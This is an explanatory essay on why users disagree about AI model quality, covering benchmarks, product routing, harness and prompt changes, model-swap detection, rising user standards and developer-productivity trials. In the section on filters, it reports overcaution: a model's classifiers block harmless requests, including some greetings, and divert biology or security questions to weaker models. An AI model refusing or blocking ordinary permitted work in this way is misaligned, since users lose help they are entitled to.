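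Models appear to have improved more slowly at everyday conversation. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) took 4,900 conversations in which users of a Chinese AI assistant had disliked an answer, and had other models answer instead. An AI judge trained on user feedback then predicted whether each new answer would satisfy the user. Later models tended to score higher. The correlation between release date and score was 0.52, where 1 would mean that each release beat all the earlier ones. With only 16 models compared, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.85.

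Claude Opus 4.7, one of the best coding models at the time, satisfied the judge in 44.5% of cases, compared with 57.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This fits Karpathy's account, in which models have improved most at technical work. But the test is narrow, since many of the researchers work at Tencent, the conversations are in Chinese, and every request had already led to a bad answer. The judge's verdicts also matched users' real feedback only 77% of the time.

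The newest models' advantage is clearest on hard tasks, provided they can use enough tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested three generations of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI with the same harness and prompts. Newer models usually scored higher when allowed to use very many tokens, because they could solve harder problems and did so more reliably. The extra tokens helped greatly in research-level mathematics and cybersecurity, but less on some other tests. Someone who gives the models only short, easy tasks would see little of this improvement.

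The best evidence against such unevenness comes from Mertens and colleagues. They had people with relevant job experience rate answers from 41 models to examples of 6,648 workplace tasks, without telling them that AI had written the answers. An answer passed if a manager would accept it without edits. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% by summer 2025. Newer models improved by broadly similar amounts in most groups of occupations and on both short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues therefore compare progress to a rising tide rather than to waves that crash over one narrow set of tasks after another.

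Mertens and colleagues also found that a task's length made little difference. When a task took a person ten times as long, the success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower. The decline in METR's data is about four times as steep, possibly because METR mostly uses software and research tasks with definite right answers. Mertens and colleagues also show that, under certain assumptions, the steepness reflects how many of a task's steps depend on one another. A report that takes a day to write may consist of many separate paragraphs, and a weak one need not ruin the rest. The 20-step calculation applies to chains of dependent steps, which are common in programming but less so in some other work.

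Their study, however, tested only written answers of at most 700 words, on tasks that came with all the necessary information. The models did not have to open files, use other software or work on a project for hours. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, before much of the recent progress in agents. The results are good evidence of broad gains in written work that a chatbot can do in one reply, but they do not show that agentic coding and everyday chat have improved equally since then. Physical work has lagged further behind. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

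### People with the same tasks can still disagree

Even when two people give a model identical tasks, they often report different amounts of improvement because they have different ideas of success. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, 60% of answers were usable without edits, but only 27% were better than an average worker's. An employer who wants acceptable drafts could therefore judge the same answers much more favorably than one who wants outstanding work.

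Itzhak and colleagues studied this problem through vibe tests. They asked 51 survey volunteers how they judge an answer, and 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well it fits their way of working. They then collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. In these they identified seven ways people vary what they test, such as how much they leave unsaid in a prompt, and eleven aspects of how people judge the result, including tone and how hard the model is to steer. They chose the comparisons for variety, so the collection doesn't measure how common each habit is.

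Their experiment with simulated users builds on these lists. The four users range from a beginner who wants clear explanations and a human touch to an advanced developer who wants concise code. A language model turns a short description of each user into a profile of what that user asks for and values. The profile guides how the coding problems are rewritten and how AI judges choose between two models' answers. If only one answer passes the problem's automatic tests, it wins. Otherwise, the judges weigh qualities such as clarity and tone.

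Even on the original problems, which were identical for both users, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, in 91% of comparisons for the advanced developer but only 3% for the beginner. GPT-5.1 tended to give brief solutions, while the smaller model explained its solutions as a tutor would. When the prompts reflected what each user wanted, GPT-5.1 won 77% of comparisons for the beginner and 58% for the developer. It could apparently explain things to a beginner already, but the standard prompts did not include that instruction.

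These numbers are less certain because AI models did the judging. Six graduate students checked a small sample, and on the original problems they agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time. On the personalised problems, where the most striking reversals occurred, the check was inconclusive. GPT-5.1 was also one of the models being compared, a judge and the main writer of the personalised prompts. Hong and colleagues found that some AI judges strongly favour models from their own family. However, GPT-5.1 was not the only judge, and the results were mostly similar when a Qwen model rewrote the prompts.

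The study is also limited to short coding problems that ended after a single answer, so it does not cover follow-up questions, long agentic projects or any work other than programming. A real beginner might ask the model with brief answers for an explanation and be satisfied a minute later. The researchers themselves chose how much weight each invented user gives each quality, and other weights could produce different winners.

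Two programmers who agree on what good code looks like and work on similar projects may still disagree about whether a model has improved, because they use different versions of a product or remember the old one differently. They can find out how much of the disagreement comes from their different mixes of tasks by recalculating both their results with the same share of each task, and any disagreement that remains must have another cause.

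### When people change what they ask for

The formula also assumes that a person's mix of tasks stays the same, but people give better models harder work. Suppose a programmer uses an old model only for small bug fixes, and it succeeds 80% of the time. A new model succeeds at 95% of bug fixes and 60% of whole features, which the old model could build only 10% of the time, so half of the programmer's requests are now for features. The overall success rate falls from 80% to 77.5%, even though the new model is better at both kinds of work.

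With this upgrade, the model has improved by 15 points on the programmer's old mix of tasks and by 32.5 points on the new mix. But the programmer sees the success rate drop by 2.5 points, spends more time dealing with failed features, and may honestly say that the new model fails more often.

People change which tasks they give AI models, so measured progress depends on whether the old or new mix of tasks is used. Economists face a similar problem when they measure inflation while people change what they buy. Using the old mix measures how much better a model does the work people used to give it, while using the new mix gives more weight to work that has only just become worth trying. These changes also complicate trials of whether AI saves people time. An office worker who still asks only for email drafts may see almost no gain on either measure, and would have to try a different kind of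 task to find out what else has changed.

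## The same product name can cover different systems

Two people who give "ChatGPT" the same task on the same day may disagree about how well it works because they are using different systems. Companies change the layers between a model and its users at different times for different customers, usually without changing the product's name.

### Free plans, voice modes and staggered launches

Until August 2025, few ChatGPT users regularly used OpenAI's best models. That month the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that fewer than 1% of free users had been using a reasoning model on any given day, as had 7% of subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. After GPT-5 launched, these figures rose to 7% and 24%. Someone who formed an opinion of AI on the free plan before then had probably never seen a model work through a problem at length.

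The voice mode in Karpathy's example misleads people in a similar way, because they naturally assume that the AI they can talk to is the company's best. When Willison wrote about it in April 2026, its self-reported knowledge cutoff was April 2024, which suggests a model from the time of GPT-4o. Spoken conversation also requires almost immediate replies, which leaves little time for reasoning.

Even paying users may not have the model everyone is discussing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in early September 2026 and planned to add subscribers over the following days. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that many paying users were left waiting, and that OpenAI reset their usage limits as compensation. A subscriber who opened ChatGPT that week to try Astra may have been testing the previous model.

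Customers can also lose access to a model they already had. In the forum thread *Temporary issue or best available model has been actually downgraded* (2026), users on free and paid plans reported that GPT-5.4 had stopped working in Codex on 10 March, leaving them with older models such as GPT-5.2. These users saw an error message, but a router can make the same substitution without showing one.

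### GPT-5's first day

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The name covered a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. The router's choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI also removed older models, including the popular GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu, so most users could not compare them with GPT-5.

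Many of them complained that GPT-5 was worse than the models it replaced. Answering questions on Reddit the next day, Altman said the router had been broken for part of the day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". He said OpenAI would adjust how the router selected models and show users more clearly which model was answering. AllMind, a news aggregator, also lists a promise to double Plus subscribers' usage limits and to look into bringing back GPT-4o.

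While the router was broken, someone who asked a hard question in the default mode could get an answer from the fast model. A subscriber who manually selected the reasoning model got performance much closer to the launch scores. Both could then post honest opinions of "GPT-5" online, though they had used different models.

The router fault doesn't explain all the complaints. Many users missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, which fixing the router could not restore, and OpenAI soon returned that model to paying customers. People had also been using different models before the launch. For a free user who had never tried a reasoning model, GPT-5 could be a large improvement even with an imperfect router. But a subscriber who had been using OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, for everything might now get quick answers from a weaker one. Altman did not say how many requests went to the wrong model,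 so outsiders cannot tell how much of the bad reception the fault caused.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that Claude had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
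| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In the company's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster at medium effort on most tasks, so Anthropic made medium the default. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic added notices about it.

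The second was a mistake. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns Claude can see why it made an edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, Anthropic wanted to delete the old reasoning once, but a bug deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug also stopped the system from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits unusually quickly.

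The third change added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text that a company includes with every request. The model was to write at most 25 words between tool uses, and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to test the effect of each, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

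Anthropic's staff could not at first reproduce the problems. Each change affected different customers on different dates, so the complaints looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, which was hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Many employees were not using exactly the same version as the public. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for engineers to find. After they began investigating it, they took more than a week to confirm the cause.

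Chance can also hide a small decline. If the 3% means three percentage points and the model previously solved 80% of tasks, a test would need about 1,400 tasks per version for the drop to be statistically significant. It would need fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks.

Anthropic doesn't explicitly say that the weights stayed the same, but it says that the API, through which developers use the models directly, and the layer that runs the models were not affected. All three faults were in the software around the model, so in late March a developer using Opus 4.6 through the API and a subscriber using it in Claude Code could reach opposite conclusions about the same weights. Between 10 and 16 April none of the three changes was in effect, so a tester with an up-to-date copy of Claude Code would have found none of these faults.

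Complaints continued after the repairs. AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* quotes posts from May that still described Opus 4.7 as inexplicably weakened. There may have been another fault, or users may have started to expect more.

### What OpenAI confirmed about Sol and Astra

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available on 9 July 2026, and within weeks some Codex users said that it had got worse. One well-documented change behind these complaints was a smaller context window, which is the amount of text that a model can take in at once. By customers' accounts, Codex's limit for Sol fell from 372,000 tokens at launch to 272,000 in mid-July. They quoted a 13 July post in which Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said that the larger window was using up more of people's subscriptions than OpenAI intended, and that the company would work to restore it within days. Customers were still asking for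 the larger window in early August.

A smaller window makes Codex compact conversations sooner, replacing the earlier part with a summary that may leave out something important. OpenAI already had evidence that compaction does harm. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported tests in which performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. The customers' explanation is therefore plausible for long sessions, though they published no measurements of the effect on Sol. The change should have made no difference in short sessions. Tibo maintained that OpenAI had tuned the limit for the best performance and cost, but he also published instructions for raising it to a million tokens.

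OpenAI confirmed other changes to Sol that summer. IT之家's *OpenAI优化GPT-5.6 Sol并放宽使用限额* (2026) reports that launch traffic reached about twice the previous peak, and that OpenAI began running Sol more efficiently, which was expected to give subscribers about 10% more usage. On 6 August, according to DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, the company made Sol's answers in ChatGPT more direct and more tightly formatted but left the API version unchanged. From that day, a ChatGPT user and an API user could both accurately say they were using GPT-5.6 Sol and get noticeably different answers.

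Many users suspected that OpenAI secretly gives customers a weaker model when its computers are busy. An OpenAI employee denied this in an online discussion, but acknowledged that the company often adjusts ChatGPT and Codex. A company can save computing power without changing a model's answers, so greater efficiency is not evidence of a weaker model.

The evidence against GPT-6 Astra is weaker. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), published on 15 September, reports that praise for Astra turned into complaints within days. Chinese-speaking users seemed to be worst affected, and many believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to low-end models. The article suggests a shortage of computing power or deliberate limits as possible causes, but quotes no statement from OpenAI about either. It also reports that some users said a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex app, released the same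 day as the article, had partly helped.

The release of an update doesn't show what was wrong before it. The Chinese complaints may also have another cause. OpenAI does not officially offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so some of these users probably reached it through resellers, who could substitute a cheaper model themselves.

Such complaints can still be valid when a company's own figures look normal. When OpenAI investigated Codex in October 2025, neither its staff's experience nor its main product statistics showed an obvious problem. The Codex team found no single large fault, but several small ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Customers had also begun to connect more external tools to Codex, which can make its results worse without any change by OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic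 both found real faults that their internal checks had missed. But both companies were investigating themselves, and outsiders saw only what they chose to publish.

### Published scores may describe another system

Companies and testers sometimes publish scores for a system that customers cannot get or would never choose. After Astra's launch, Fortune (2026) noticed that OpenAI had raised Sol's score on its internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said it was considering restoring the lower score because the higher one came from a level of reasoning that customers could not buy. METR (2026) received two versions of Sol to evaluate, the final one and a "railfree" one.

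The harness made a larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out for themselves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's own settings. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, and Sol needed a sixth as many output tokens.

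OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but it is not obvious which score is fairer. ARC's designers chose a plain harness to treat all models alike and make their weaknesses easier to see. Raschka points out that developers usually train a model with one main harness in mind, so tests on a shared harness may underestimate how well it works in its own. The plain harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while OpenAI's is better for predicting what a Codex customer will get. Anyone comparing Astra's 99.9% at launch with Sol's earlier 7.8% on the same benchmark would need to know which harness produced each score.

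The older model in a launch comparison can change too. In a safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that the figures for previous models came from recent snapshots and might differ slightly from those it had published before.

### Filters that hand a request to a weaker model

Anthropic designed its Fable models to pass some requests to a weaker model. Separate programs called classifiers check each request for dangerous content, and if they block it, an Opus model may answer instead. When Anthropic first offered this feature to developers, its guide listed Opus 4.8 as the only fallback for Fable 5. Under the current rules, given in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Opus 4.8 takes only requests about offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware, while Opus 5 takes those about biology, chemistry and a narrow set of AI development tasks.

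In Claude's apps, the user sees a notice and a label on the answer. But the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, so someone who overlooks the notice may blame Fable for the weaker model's answers. The classifiers also check files, search results and the app's memory of earlier conversations, so text the user never typed can cause the switch. Developers who use the API get a refusal instead, unless they have set up a fallback.

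These rules make Fable 5's test scores hard to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked second on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a score of 93.18%. When the testers counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 55.56% and it ranked 94th. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself, 17.6% on those diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple average across tasks, about 15% of them were diverted.

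Someone who wants to know how capable Fable 5's weights are should ignore blocked requests, but a biologist deciding whether to pay for it should count them. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* gives an average for all users, which is a poor guide to a biologist's experience, since Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology research. On 6 August Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier that it says blocks far fewer harmless requests. A biologist who gave up on Fable 5 in July and a colleague who first tried it in September could therefore reasonably disagree about it.

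Companies don't always tell users about a switch so clearly. After the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI moved some customers to another model when its systems flagged their activity as possible misuse for hacking. According to a company notice quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI was still planning to add notifications of these switches throughout Codex.

### Changed behaviour is not the same as lost capability

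People who believe that companies weaken their models often cite a study from 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4, so the model had certainly changed. They asked each snapshot whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The blog post *Yes, the models got dumber* compares this to a bridge losing 95% of its strength in three months.

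But all 500 numbers were prime, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). When they tested numbers that were not prime, the March snapshot nearly always answered "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always answered "not prime". In most cases, neither checked for divisors. On a list of primes, always answering "prime" scores 100% and always answering "not prime" scores 0%, though neither method tests whether a number is prime. On a list with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, each would score 50%.

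Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour, which further training can easily change. The study's programming results also reflected a change in behaviour. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly as code dropped from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June snapshot added formatting marks around the code. The test counted these answers as failures without checking whether the code itself was correct.

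Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the prime-number test with 500 primes and 500 other numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% for the March snapshot to 51% for the June one. This suggests the March snapshot did better than guessing, and that the reply went too far in treating the two as equally bad. The researchers attributed part of the fall to the June snapshot being less likely to reason step by step when told to. That is again a change in behaviour, and a different prompt might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. To show that a model has lost a capability, a tester has to try several reasonable prompts and find that none works.

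The distinction is little help to a customer whose software has stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change in behaviour can ruin prompts and products that people have spent months building. Such a customer can correctly say that the service got worse, but has no basis for saying that the model became less intelligent.

### Detecting a swapped model

When a company doesn't reveal which model is answering, outsiders can look for evidence in the answers. Models are bad at choosing randomly. When asked for a random number from 1 to 10, each model tends to pick some numbers more often than others, and this pattern can help identify the model. 快科技 recommended that Astra users try a web page that uses this method. The user gives the model three random challenges and pastes the answers into the page, which estimates which GPT model wrote them.

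Suppose a known snapshot answers 7 to a particular request 60% of the time. Someone sends that request to a suspect service 50 times, each in a new conversation, and gets 7 only 18 times instead of the expected 30. The known snapshot would answer 7 that rarely in about one of every 2,000 such tests, so chance is a poor explanation.

More powerful tests compare whole answers to many prompts. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin take one set of answers, *x*, from a reference model and another, *y*, from the service. With a function *k* that measures how similar two texts are, they calculate:

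*D*² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*)

The first two terms measure how similar the answers within each set are to one another, and the last measures how similar they are across the sets. If the same model wrote both sets, *D*² should be close to zero. To judge whether *D*² is too large for that, a tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate it, repeating this many times. If the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the two sets probably come from different systems.

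Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time, using about ten answers per prompt. They then ran it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's original weights.

These tests can show that two systems differ, but not why or which is better. A new system prompt or a lower reasoning effort can change the answers as much as new weights can. ChatGPT also adds its own instructions, so its answers may differ from those of the same snapshot in the API. False alarms are another problem when many people run the tests. At a 5% significance threshold, about 500 of 10,000 users with the correct model would get a false alarm, and those 500 are the most likely to post their results.

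### What a claim must state

"Astra got dumber this week" is impossible to check. For someone else to test a claim like this, it has to include:

- **Snapshot:** the exact version if the company reveals it, and any label showing that another model answered.
- **Effort:** the reasoning setting, and whether the user chose it or left it at the default, which the company may have changed.
- **Harness:** the app or API and its version number, with any tools and instructions that the user added.
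- **Tier:** the subscription plan, and whether the user bought it from the developer or a reseller.
- **Date:** when the user tried the new system and when they tried the one they are comparing it with.

Chat apps rarely show which snapshot of a model they are using, so a subscriber often can't find out. Unless the company publishes a log of its changes, the subscriber can make a claim about the product but not about the model.

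A better version of the complaint might read: "On 16 September, Astra fixed 16 of my 20 saved bugs at high effort, in Codex version 26.908.70816 on a Plus plan. On 23 September, with the same version and settings, it fixed 11." A drop from 16 to 11 out of 20 could easily be due to chance, but anyone with the same plan and version can now run the test on more bugs.

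## Whether users can tell that a model has improved

A user who has run the same twenty saved bugs through two date-stamped versions of a model has results to show other people. Most users have only a memory of the old model and an impression of the new one. How far to trust such impressions depends on what the person is judging. People can often pick the better of two answers side by side, but they are less reliable when they compare today's answers with last year's from memory. Experienced programmers have even been wrong about whether AI was saving them time.

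### Choosing between two answers

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can compare language models for free. A visitor types a request and gets answers from two models that the site picks. The visitor then votes for the better answer, or votes that they tie or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation is unlikely to influence the result.

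*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the site's public log from May 2023 to August 2024. When voters chose a winner between two models rated at least 20 points apart, they chose the higher-rated one 66.7% of the time. The ratings come from the votes themselves, so this figure measures agreement among voters, not whether they are right. But voters clearly noticed progress. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win.

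Combining many users' comparisons can reveal an improvement that many of those users miss. Suppose everyone gives two models the same kind of work and picks a winner each time, and the new model wins two-thirds of the comparisons. If each user makes ten comparisons, about one in seven will see a tie, and one in thirteen will prefer the old model more often than the new one. Among a million users, more than 75,000 could honestly post that the new model is worse, simply because of bad luck.

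### Standards rise as models improve

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to know why people so often say a model has declined. They selected 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that should not have changed, because the developer had published them as dated snapshots or because their weights were public and fixed. If verdicts on such a pair change, the likely cause is a change in the voters, their requests or the website.

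Verdicts on the same models became steadily harsher. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that appeared often in both 2023 and 2024, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how a person votes. Each voter has an acceptance threshold, *r*, which is the quality an answer must reach before the voter will accept it. If the two answers seem to the voter to have quality *a* and *b*, the voter rejects both when:

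max(*a*, *b*) < *r*

Suppose a voter comparing two answers rejects both if neither meets the voter's threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. If the answers are worth 6 and 4 out of 10, a voter with a threshold of 5 picks the first. A year later the same voter, now used to better models, has a threshold of 7 and rejects both. The answers haven't changed, and the first would still win if the voter had to choose.

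If users' standards rise, they should become less likely to call a response good enough, but their judgments of which response is better should stay about the same. This happened in 2024, the year most of the votes come from. From January to August, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs of models rose by about 14 points. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share had no trend and probably changed by less than 2 points. That share fell by several points in 2023, but there were far fewer votes then.

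Harder requests could produce the same pattern. The log omits the requests themselves but records their language and several signs of difficulty. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for these, the rise was still 1.63 points a month, and on easy English requests with a single answer it was 1.30. Redesigns of the website did not explain the rise either. However, everything the log records about the conversations explains only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair, so the log may miss much of what makes a request hard. Some of the rise could still come from changes in what people asked.

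Verdicts could also have become harsher without anyone changing their mind, if sceptics replaced early enthusiasts, so Chen and colleagues compared voters with themselves over time. Among 24,508 voters whose votes in the log spanned at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30 points a month, though this figure rests on only 11,642 votes. The log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office.

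Later newcomers were stricter too. With each month that passed, a newcomer's first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". They had not voted on the site before, so they probably brought higher standards from using AI elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one round did not make people harsher in the next, which suggests that standards shift gradually.

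Across the whole site, voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% of the time in August 2024, although the models had become much better. Satisfaction can therefore stay flat while models improve rapidly, which supports people who think improvement has been large.

Researchers can measure rising standards by having people judge the same unchanged models, called frozen references, in every period. Suppose users reject 15% of a chatbot's answers in March and 21% in June, while their rejection rate for the frozen references rises by 5 percentage points. Rising standards would then explain 5 points of the chatbot's 6-point increase, leaving one point to be explained by something else.

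Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 frozen models with many votes. Judged separately, 17 of them seemed to be getting significantly worse, and the average rise in "both are bad" votes was 1.40 points a month. For each model, they then estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that drift from the model's own results, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall, so the correction can be wrong for an individual model.

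The data end in August 2024, before most people had used a reasoning model or a capable agent, and nobody knows whether standards have kept rising at the same pace. The voters were also volunteers who enjoy comparing AI models. The votes cannot show whether people became more demanding or better at spotting faults. The difference matters because a voter who has learned to notice invented citations is right to reject answers they would once have accepted.

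A company can fairly cite this research when customers say an unchanged model has slowly got worse over many months. It is a much weaker reply to complaints about a sudden change. At 1.71 points a month, a week of rising standards adds about one rejected answer in every 250, which no customer would notice.

### Descriptions colour impressions

Arena hides the models' names, but ordinary users know which product they are using and have usually heard something about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They assigned 162 people in the United States to one of six models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Each participant first saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a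 stronger model than the one they would use for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest.

Before using the model, participants with an oversold one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those with an undersold one. Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny phrases from sets of initials. After the tasks the ratings were closer together, but Morabito and colleagues say the gap did not fully close. They give no statistical test of the remaining gap, so the evidence that the effect lasts is weaker than the evidence that it exists at the start.

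The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, and the model's description made no significant difference. But quality did not predict how people's ratings of the model changed during the session. Ratings rose when the model met or exceeded expectations, and when people became more confident about working with it. A one-standard-deviation increase in how well the model met expectations was associated with a rise of about half a standard deviation in the ratings. The same increase in quality was associated with almost no change in usefulness ratings and a small, statistically insignificant rise in intelligence ratings.

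Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' ratings reflect how a model was described to them rather than how good it is, which goes further than their evidence. GPT-5 alone scored most of the inputs to the quality measure, and on a sample that people also scored, its scores agreed only weakly with theirs. The human raters agreed no better with one another. Such noisy scores could hide a real link between quality and ratings. It is also unsurprising that people who said the model beat their expectations raised their opinion of it. Participants whose model was oversold had weaker models on average, because the best model can't be oversold, so some of their disappointment reflected the model's actual quality.

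The experiment shows that a description can change how people see a model before they use it. An exciting launch could make a small improvement seem large at first, then disappoint users if the product falls short. A rumour that a company has weakened its model could make the model seem worse even if it hasn't changed, although the experiment did not test rumours. The experiment also lasted one session, and someone who uses a model all day for months has many more chances to correct a false first impression.

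Morabito and colleagues suggest that expectations also distort votes on Chatbot Arena. The site hides the models' names, so this can happen only when voters recognise a model from its style. Their finding is a better reason to distrust reviews by people who know which model they are testing than to distrust Arena votes.

The descriptions also changed how people worked. On the task with initials, people with an undersold model wrote fewer, longer messages and built on its suggestions more often. People with an oversold model sent more short commands, and their final phrases were closer to the model's wording. Two colleagues who have heard different things about a new release may therefore give it different instructions and see different behavior, though the quality of participants' work in this experiment was much the same.

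### Felt speed and measured speed

Programmers often say that AI makes them much faster. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers said this and were wrong. The models in the trial are long out of date, so its result is weak evidence about today's tools. But it remains the clearest demonstration that people can use AI for months and misjudge its effect on their work.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to their large, well-known software projects for an average of five years. The programmers completed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

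The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when AI was allowed. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

The programmers recorded their own times for each task, so their general impression differed from their own records. They were also reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged the difference AI made. This is hard to learn from experience, because a programmer normally does a task only once, either with AI or without it, and has to imagine how long the alternative would have taken.

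Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output. They were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why it felt faster, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that people were trading speed for ease.

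Becker and colleagues warned readers not to generalise from the slowdown. They found signs that it arose partly because the programmers knew their projects well and the projects were large and old. Someone building a small app from scratch could have gained a lot from the same tools. The trial therefore supports the claim that good test scores did not guarantee useful help, but it does not refute a beginner who said in spring 2025 that AI had doubled their speed.

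### A misleading minus sign and some missing tasks

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools. It covered 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first one, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explained in February why they did not trust the results. These are the estimates from both trials:

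| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | A 100-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 minutes |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 minutes |

METR calculates the change like this:

change = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

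A minus sign therefore means that tasks took less time. METR reported "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. The estimate for the returning programmers had moved by 37 points, from a slowdown to a speedup, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes it as "essentially unchanged". That description would make sense if the second trial had found another slowdown of nearly a fifth.

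Other readers overstated the same number, presenting it as proof that AI makes programmers 18% more productive. The blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) responds to them. Both of the second trial's intervals include zero, so its results are compatible with no effect.

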